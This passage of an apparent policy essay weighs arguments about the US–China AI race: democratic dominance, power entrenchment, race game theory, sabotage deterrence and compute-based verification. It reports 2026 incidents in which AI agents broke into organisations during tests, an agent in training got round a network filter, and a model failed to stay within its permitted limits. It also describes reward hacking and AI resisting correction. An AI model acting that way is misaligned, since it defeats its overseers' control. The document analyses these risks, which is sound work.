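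In a June 2026 critique for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan points out that the developing world appears only once in Amodei's plan for a coalition, as a recipient of benefits that the members might choose to share. Yet many poorer countries are especially exposed to AI's dangers, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their cyber defences are weak and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan thinks that democracies, which claim authority on democratic grounds, would damage their standing by shutting these countries out of the rule-making. On Pettit's theory, generosity would not solve the problem, because the recipients have to keep the coalition happy if it can withdraw its benefits whenever it likes.

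The summary in computer scientist Aditya Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) says that countries other than the United States and China have "little say" in how developers build and test AI or how governments regulate it. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), he cites estimates that the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent, and all other countries together 18 per cent.

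These figures show dependence but not yet domination. A country that dislikes American terms may still be able to buy AI from China, and the threat to do so gives it some bargaining power. It would lose that option if the United States became dominant. Smaller countries may therefore be better off if neither side wins outright, even if they would much rather deal with the American government than the Chinese one.

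The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer dispute Pettit's idea of freedom, arguing that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, a power that will almost certainly leave people alone takes away little of their freedom, and American dominance could be far better than Chinese dominance. Pettit can agree that a cruel master is worse than a kind one. His argument is a reason to oppose dominance by anyone, but a much weaker reason for a democracy to give up a modest lead. It also does not settle which power would be preferable if one is going to dominate.

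### How an advantage could become permanent

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, his allies turned on him, crowds filled the streets or a foreign army arrived. Aschenbrenner argues that robotic soldiers and police would suppress the crowds. Davidson and colleagues add that a ruler could replace even his closest allies with loyal machines, and leave behind AI systems that kept pursuing his goals long after his death.

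The Forethought report concedes that foreign states might still prevent such a regime from becoming permanent if it controlled only one country. But if the United States were already powerful enough to overrule every other state, a group that seized control in Washington would inherit that power, and nobody outside the country could remove it. A democracy that won dominance to protect freedom would therefore make any later failure of its own politics much more dangerous, including failures under leaders who had no part in the original decision.

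A faction could entrench itself without a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state has sole access to AI that excels at persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslides, and he uses the same systems to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against his opponents. He dissolves the legislature only when almost nobody left could stop him.

A company with a monopoly on the best AI could eventually own most of the country's resources, perhaps without breaking the law, if it kept growing faster than the rest of the economy. Antitrust cases often take years, and American law allows a monopoly that a firm has gained without anti-competitive behaviour. But Davidson and colleagues do not say how plausible this path is, and their own figures give a reason to doubt it. The cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed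 to match a given level of performance falls threefold each year. Poorer rivals can often copy a frontier model's abilities within a year or two, so a monopoly would last only if the leader stayed well ahead of them.

Permanent entrenchment is the most speculative part of the case. It requires AI that keeps following a ruler's wishes for generations, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. An AI that secretly had other goals might help a dictator gain power and then take it from him, but everyone else would be no better off.

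### Amodei's limits

Amodei proposes restrictions on democracies because he thinks they could misuse AI too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* explains how he applies this rule to four technologies.

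| Technology | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance with AI | Never against a democracy's own people; legitimate against autocratic adversaries |
| Mass propaganda with AI | Never against a democracy's own people; legitimate against autocratic adversaries |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Legitimate for defending democracy, but dangerous if too few people control them |
| AI that plans national strategy | Legitimate for defending democracy, but dangerous if too few people control it |

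Mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal under the Fourth Amendment, but Amodei worries that AI will create situations that existing law doesn't cover. He therefore wants new legislation to protect civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment.

These limits would make several of the scenarios above harder to carry out. A president who could not lawfully monitor the whole population would have more trouble finding and punishing his opponents. But Amodei's absolute bans do not cover autonomous weapons or strategic AI, which would be the most useful tools in a coup. His main concern about these is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues share this concern, and Amodei's plan needs something as definite as their rule that no single person should direct enough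 military AI to stage a coup.

His limits protect foreigners even less. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", including by winning the information war. Some people under those governments would welcome uncensored news, but others would be targets of foreign surveillance and propaganda, with no way to hold those responsible to account. A government that built these tools for use abroad could also use them at home, with only the law to stop it.

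A constitutional amendment might also take too long. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The states can move fast when they agree, and in 1971 they ratified a lower voting age in about 100 days. But surveillance and military power are much more divisive subjects, and Amodei thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two away.

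### Whether a democracy could correct its mistakes

Aschenbrenner trusts free societies partly because they can correct errors. Voters can remove a bad government, judges can stop an illegal programme and journalists can expose a secret one. A dictatorship has weaker versions of these remedies or none, which is a good reason to prefer a democracy if the choice is between the two.

Democracies have also recovered from serious damage. Davidson and colleagues list Poland and Venezuela among the relatively mature democracies where leaders have weakened the checks on their own power. Polish voters were able to remove the governing party in 2023 because elections still decided who governed. Venezuela's government stayed in office after a 2024 election that it had lost, according to tally sheets published by the opposition.

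Powerful AI could undermine a democracy's ability to correct its mistakes in two ways. First, courts and legislatures often take years to act, while a company or agency with self-improving AI might pull far ahead within months. Second, some mistakes damage the institutions that would have to correct them. A court can strike down a bad surveillance law, but it can't do much about an army of machines that doesn't follow its rulings. The argument that democracies correct themselves is therefore strongest if a democracy sets limits before it gains this power. How well American institutions have restrained the government so far is a separate, factual question.

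### If someone will hold the power anyway

Advocates can accept all these dangers and still argue that somebody will have this power, so it had better be a democracy. If the only alternative to American dominance were Chinese dominance, the possibility of an American coup would be a reason to put stronger limits on the American government and its AI companies, but a poor reason to let China win.

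But the reply assumes that one country must end up dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. They also find it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and argue that each country's behaviour affects the other's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the earlier paper, so this is not independent support, and China's intentions could change. Still, an American government that treated Chinese dominance as the only alternative to its own might race when it didn't have to, and give Beijing a reason to do the same.

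The reply also barely addresses who would control the AI within the winning country. Particular officials and executives would instruct the model, rather than the democracy as a whole, and a hurried, secret project would give everyone else less chance to choose or restrain them.

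## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics accept almost everything the advocates of racing believe and still reject the race. Suppose that superintelligence is coming, that whoever controls it could overpower every other state, and that a democracy would use it better than a dictatorship. Racing could still be a bad way to protect the democracies. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons: the United States might lose a race it started, it might provoke a war, and humans might lose control of the AI, in which case it would matter little who built it.

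Tegmark's objection to Amodei's entente is based on loss of control. He calls the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. He wants each country to build powerful AI tools that people can control and, for its own protection, to stop its companies from going beyond them. His argument is overwhelming if loss of control is nearly certain, but much weaker if the chance is 5 per cent.

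The most ordinary of the three dangers is that the United States loses the race. At most one country can win, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a developer willing to abandon safety may finish first, because precautions take time. If American racing also led China to start racing when it had not been, the United States would have turned a competition it was leading into a more dangerous one it could lose.

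### When racing stops being the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the advocates' reasoning in numbers, which they then revise in three steps. Each number is the value of an outcome to one country, and its rival is in the same situation.

| Outcome for one country | Advocates' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
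|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advocates' column gives the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and if its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the rival does.

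The two philosophers first cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Racing is still the better choice for a country, by 4 to 3 if its rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if its rival races. Showing that a race would be terrible is therefore not enough to show that a country should stay out of it.

Next they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is true of strict dominance, since the two choices are now equally good if the rival holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

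The answer changes only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because, they argue, countries that cooperated could agree on safety rules, share research and reduce the danger of war. Each country then does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, the country gets 5 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt.

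So the case against racing also depends on mutual restraint being better than racing alone. Advocates of racing can fairly object to how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach this assumption, because the extra value of mutual restraint comes from agreements, and the two philosophers decline to estimate how likely those are.

They could have made the point more simply. They count the dangers of hurrying only when both countries hurry, yet a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI or come under attack. If those dangers brought the value of racing alone below 3, the trust dilemma would follow without any optimism about treaties. An advocate of racing could answer that a country with no competitor has no reason to hurry. But that country would then be leading carefully, which nobody in this dispute opposes.

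Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. They also warn readers to rely only on the order of their numbers. In a footnote, they say human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a country might do better not to race even if its rival did.

### How much trust a country would need

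Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, but with a far bigger reward for restraint. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. They justify these values by arguing that anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower armies should also expect the attempt to build it to risk war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

A trust dilemma is stable when both countries hold back and also when both race, because in either case neither gains by switching alone. A country should hold back if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. That chance must be above one in three on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, but one in nine is enough on Katzke and Futerman's. Because their threshold is low, Katzke and Futerman think countries could rely on imperfect methods of checking each other's compliance. The payoffs behind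 these fractions are invented, so they can't be used to work out how far Washington should trust Beijing, but they do show that a government needs less trust the more it fears the race.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will choose the 10 per cent risk.

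The example depends heavily on treating those two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. Leaving aside the benefits of superintelligence, the United States should then hold back if it thinks domination is less than about four-ninths as bad as extinction. Many people who would hate to live under Chinese domination might still agree that it is, because a conquered people can hope for something better.

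Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have also modelled the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) frames it as a prisoner's dilemma, as the advocates do. But according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), this model bridges the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. It accounts for what states earn from AI on the way to AGI, and for their beliefs about what AGI will cost and when it will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

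The kind of game a government faces therefore depends on what it believes about the race, and an analyst can't determine it by logic alone. A government that thinks a lone racer would win safely faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks even the winner would probably regret it faces a trust dilemma. Governments also have more than two choices. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race instead of trying to win or slow it.

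### Why a rival might attack first

Advocates of racing expect superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a rival foresaw this, any attack it made would have to come before the system was working, because afterwards the rival would be at the mercy of the system's owner.

Short of all-out nuclear war, the rival could use hackers, conventional missiles or conceivably a small nuclear weapon against data centres and chip factories. It might gamble that Washington would not risk American cities to avenge a data centre, if it believed that the alternative was permanent subjection. Amodei gave Beijing some reason to believe this when he wrote of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

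According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of such a war in only three situations, and each one weakens the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the project would need enormous data centres, large amounts of electricity and thousands of specialists, all of which foreign governments can watch.
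- China might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the spare months that were supposed to make it safe.

Espionage creates a similar problem. The United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal its models, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues oppose a race but doubt parts of this argument. Drawing on a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, because nobody knows whether hackers could do enough damage to stop a large AI programme.

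During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly designing better AI. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its own.

A preventive attack is unlikely while governments doubt that superintelligence is near. The attacker would have to believe that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, that a strike would work, and that the victim would not retaliate with full force. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence is close and would be decisive, and he expects Beijing to come to agree, so he has to take the danger of an attack seriously. Kahl, who compares AI to electricity, does not have to, but in his view racing would not win a decisive advantage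 either.

Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage can become a stable deterrent. The same threat gives a country deciding whether to race reason to expect that rivals would interfere before it finished.

### Why hurrying makes AI harder to control

People would lose control of AI if it acted against their intentions and they could no longer correct it. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a very capable system might resist correction whatever its goal, even without any hostility to people.

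Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though that doesn't mean they expected it to succeed. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a 2023 review that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that it didn't exist.

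Racing would make the problem harder even if the risk started small. To explain why, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At any time, developers know how to handle AI up to a certain level of ability. They use tests to detect when a new system is about to exceed that level, and must then stop until safety research catches up. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gets little benefit from the tests.

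Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Advocates reply that safety research needs advanced systems to study, and that those systems may eventually do much of the research themselves. That may well be true, but it is a reason to reach each new level and then pause there for a while, which a race discourages.

Technical success would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could cause one, and only one of them involves a system with the wrong goals. In the other four, the people in control of an obedient system could misuse it, a rival could start a war to stop it from being built, a series of smaller disruptions could bring down institutions, or people could gradually hand over decisions under competitive pressure until they no longer governed themselves. Preventing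 most of these takes laws and diplomacy, which computers can't speed up very much.

Katzke and Futerman link the risk of losing control of an AI to the decisive advantage that countries are racing for. To give one country that advantage, a system would have to outclass every rival's AI and army. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene, so the advantage would probably have to come from a very sudden jump in ability. But control methods that worked on the previous system are most likely to fail during a sudden jump. An advocate who expects superintelligence to be decisive should therefore be less confident that anyone could control it.

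### What a lead does for safety

Advocates reply that a country far enough ahead doesn't have to hurry, which is a good answer to much of this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of when that answer works.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety of 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

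A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the first team's enmity. Enmity runs from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower overtake it. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *d* and the enmity *e*. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then also the value it can expect from winning. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. The follower stops trying to overtake when the two are equal:

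*s* − *d* = *s* × (1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d* / *e*

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2. If the enmity falls to 0.5, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster drops from 80 to 60 per cent.

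Both camps can use this result. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while enmity stays at 1 also gives a safety of 0.4, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei would predict. Armstrong and colleagues themselves recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

But a policy can change both the lead and enmity at once. Suppose an American policy raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but damages relations enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. Safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, even though the United States is further ahead. Export controls might have this effect, although nobody has measured enmity between countries on such a scale.

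The moral case for a democratic lead can also raise enmity. An American official who believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny will put enmity near 1 and accept more danger to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

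Less obviously, knowing the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster in the model. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both know both capabilities, the chance averages 67 per cent, because a leader who can see a close rival takes fewer precautions. With five teams that know every team's capability, it rises to 83 per cent.

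Roussel and colleagues extend the model by allowing loss of control to be much worse than defeat. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent of the other critics. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads and which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. It also assumes that a country that pauses can still win, which favours pausing.

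In one version of the model, two evenly matched countries compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Both will race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If they think the harm would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races.

If one country has a lead of 0.2, another outcome becomes possible, in which the leader pauses while the follower races. This happens when the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of victory. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 6, because only the follower might cause one, but the leader's chance of winning also falls from 88 per cent to 62. This outcome fairly represents what advocates of a careful lead propose. They are right that a lead can reduce the risk, but a leader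 that uses it to pause gives the follower a real chance of winning.

### Whether the leaders slowed down in 2026

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead for safety makes two large assumptions: that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington would then care enough about safety to give up part of its lead for it. Events in 2026 tested the second assumption.

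In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly matches the model's prediction that a developer with a small lead will take little care. Advocates can cite this as proof that caution depends on being ahead, while critics can cite it as proof that competition makes even a company founded to be careful less cautious.

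But the competitor may be another American company. Anthropic's closest rival is OpenAI, and a national lead over China does not put either company ahead of the other. On 7 September, their best models tied for first place in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). American companies can therefore all feel that they have no time to spare, even when the United States is months ahead of China.

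Both companies nevertheless slowed down that summer. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

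OpenAI paused work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had got round a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal story.

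These pauses fit the Armstrong model badly. OpenAI had no clear lead over Anthropic, so the model predicts almost no caution, yet OpenAI paused twice. One explanation is that disaster in the model comes without warning, after somebody has already won. In 2026 the warnings came early, and the company responsible bore many of the consequences. OpenAI had to explain itself to the firm its agents had attacked, and by September to a Senate inquiry. It may have paused to protect itself as much as humanity.

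The pauses are weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim. Both companies slowed down because their own systems had broken rules, not because they had decided that America's lead left time for safety research. At first, they slowed down only for weeks. OpenAI began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

Amodei tried to turn these separate pauses into a common policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman agreed the industry had to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's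 commitment. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

This is how a company behaves in a trust dilemma, though it is also easy to call it hypocrisy. Anthropic would accept a slower pace if the others did, but would lose customers if it slowed down alone. Outside evaluators cost it relatively little, so it could promise them without waiting for other companies. Coordinating on pace requires every company to take part, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested within days that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

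Using up a national lead would require all the American companies to slow down together. The federal government could make them do so, but President Trump refused. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in late September that he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his reasoning from earlier that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that the United States would stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a president willing to use up some of the lead, but Trump treats it as something to protect.

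## The case for shared control or a balance of power

Some people oppose both an American and a Chinese lead because they think no single country should control the most powerful AI. A few would keep the rivals roughly level by letting each disrupt a project that threatened the rest. Others want governments to run the most dangerous work together, or to agree on limits. All these proposals require governments to know a lot about what happens in one another's laboratories.

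### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known plan for preventing any one state from pulling ahead in AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the attempt rather than wait to be dominated. If every state expects this, none has much to gain by trying. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists because data centres are hard to defend.

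Sabotage could start quietly, with a spy or hacker spoiling a training run so that the model came out worse than its developers expected. If that failed, the attacker could target the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Ordinary competition in AI would continue.

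Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage has to happen before an AI project has hurt anyone, so the attacker must be able to tell a bid for dominance from normal business. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

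The red line is also hard to draw. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that does AI research by itself. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence, objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line is hard to recognise and may come too late for anyone to act. Laboratories automate their research gradually, so there may be no obvious point at which they cross it. A breach of a limit on computing power would be easier to detect, but enforcing that limit by sabotage would mean attacking companies for what they already do routinely.

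Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could also lead to escalation. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems were already compromised. Both sides might then fight because both expected to win.

Sabotage also mostly just delays a project, since a developer can restore a model from a copy and replace its chips. The victim would learn to hide and protect its next project. The standoff therefore lasts only while both countries' laboratories remain vulnerable to sabotage, which is a problem for Americans who want to secure US laboratories against Chinese spies.

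The plan's advantage is that it needs neither trust nor a treaty. Two governments that feared sabotage might even welcome inspectors, who could show each that it had no reason to attack. But without inspectors, the plan is a poor basis for stability because it depends on frightened officials guessing correctly about a rival's software.

### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments have tried once before to put a decisive technology under joint control. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, released a plan for the international control of atomic energy. It was written by a panel under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. The panel concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, because much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb. It therefore proposed that an international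 authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants.

This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Any country that enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out why it was doing so. The panel also wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs. The plan therefore included a balance of power in case joint control failed.

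President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

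Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Even if the Americans later gave those up, they would still know how to build them. The Soviet Union would also have faced punishment by a body in which America's friends had the majority. Stalin may have been determined to get a bomb whatever he was offered, in which case a fairer offer would have failed too.

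An atomic-style authority for AI would face the same dispute over who goes first, along with some new problems. Unlike a uranium plant, a model can be copied onto a few disks and stolen. Private companies own the leading laboratories, so the authority would have to take over or closely supervise some of the world's most valuable businesses. But very few factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could start there.

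### Who would own a joint project

A more modest version of joint control would begin among allies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the US government should merge American companies' AGI projects. A merged project would have more chips and might get further ahead of China, and the government could guard it more heavily. But China might respond by speeding up its own work. A single project would also have no domestic competitor to expose its misconduct or offer its customers an alternative. The paper tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power.

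An international project could restore some of those checks by giving other governments a vote. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and his colleague Rose Hadshar took a model from the satellite industry in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was a consortium that the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with 61 per cent of the shares, but rules that took effect in 1973 capped each member's votes at 40 per cent. The arrangement appealed to Washington because it could lead from the start and still bring in partners, who gained more say as the system grew.

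Intelsat suggests that a leading country will sometimes accept a smaller share for a wider network. It gives less reason to expect rivals to join, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing network, Intersputnik. An AI project without China would be close to Amodei's entente, though with real voting rights for the junior members. Including China would require the US and Chinese governments to share their most sensitive technology.

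Votes would also matter less if one member had physical control. If the main data centres stood in Texas, an American president could send troops to take them, whatever the board decided. Members would need to divide the computing power between countries, as the Lilienthal panel wanted to divide the atomic plants, or encrypt the model so that it would not run without several governments' keys. They would also have to check that nobody was secretly running a separate project. Even if all this worked, the joint project could become the dominant power, and people in countries without a vote would have no more control over it than over the American government.

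In 2026, MacAskill proposed a global convention instead of a ready-made institution. Governments would agree in advance on a sign that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. When that sign appeared, frontier development would pause briefly while countries met to draft treaties on what came next. This avoids asking governments to make large concessions now over something that many of them think is science fiction. However, the leading country would have to keep its promise to pause when it was most tempted to break it, with evidence that its own AI was pulling ahead. A short pause would also leave little time for negotiation, since diplomats have often needed years to agree on much less.

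### Limits that inspectors could check

Governments could keep their separate laboratories and agree on limits to the AI they develop. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a plan for a negotiated slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Aschenbrenner objects that a country could gain everything by cheating, and any such deal has to address this risk. Most proposals try to do so by monitoring compute, because large data centres are easier to find than a change in a computer program.

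Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched that record. They could do this without reading all of a company's code, but they would need to know where the chips were and trust that nobody had tampered with them. A government that makes its own chips could also leave some unregistered.

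A lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller clusters of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in 2025 that would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about the number in two ordinary AI servers. Inspectors would be unlikely to find every such cluster in a country that wanted to hide some.

The problem gets worse each year because developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, if a treaty banned training runs large enough to produce some dangerous ability, a run one-hundredth of that size would produce it after a little over four years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. A treaty could slow this by restricting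 research into more efficient methods, but that would mean policing what scientists write and discuss.

Compute limits could probably delay a huge, visible project for some years, but they couldn't permanently rule out a small, secret one. Whether such limits are enough depends on what a small project could achieve. If superintelligence takes enormous data centres, imperfect inspection may be good enough. Rendall and colleagues add that more capable AI might help governments to monitor agreements and make binding commitments, though both sides would then have to trust the AI.

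Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du ask for much less in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They argue that the United States can benefit from cooperating with China on safety without trusting it, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries would suffer if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through shared software and supply chains, so both gain by containing it. But they admit that a laboratory that reports a failure bears the burden of doing so and may show attackers a weakness. Their proposal could reduce accidents without changing the contest for dominance.

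### China's offer

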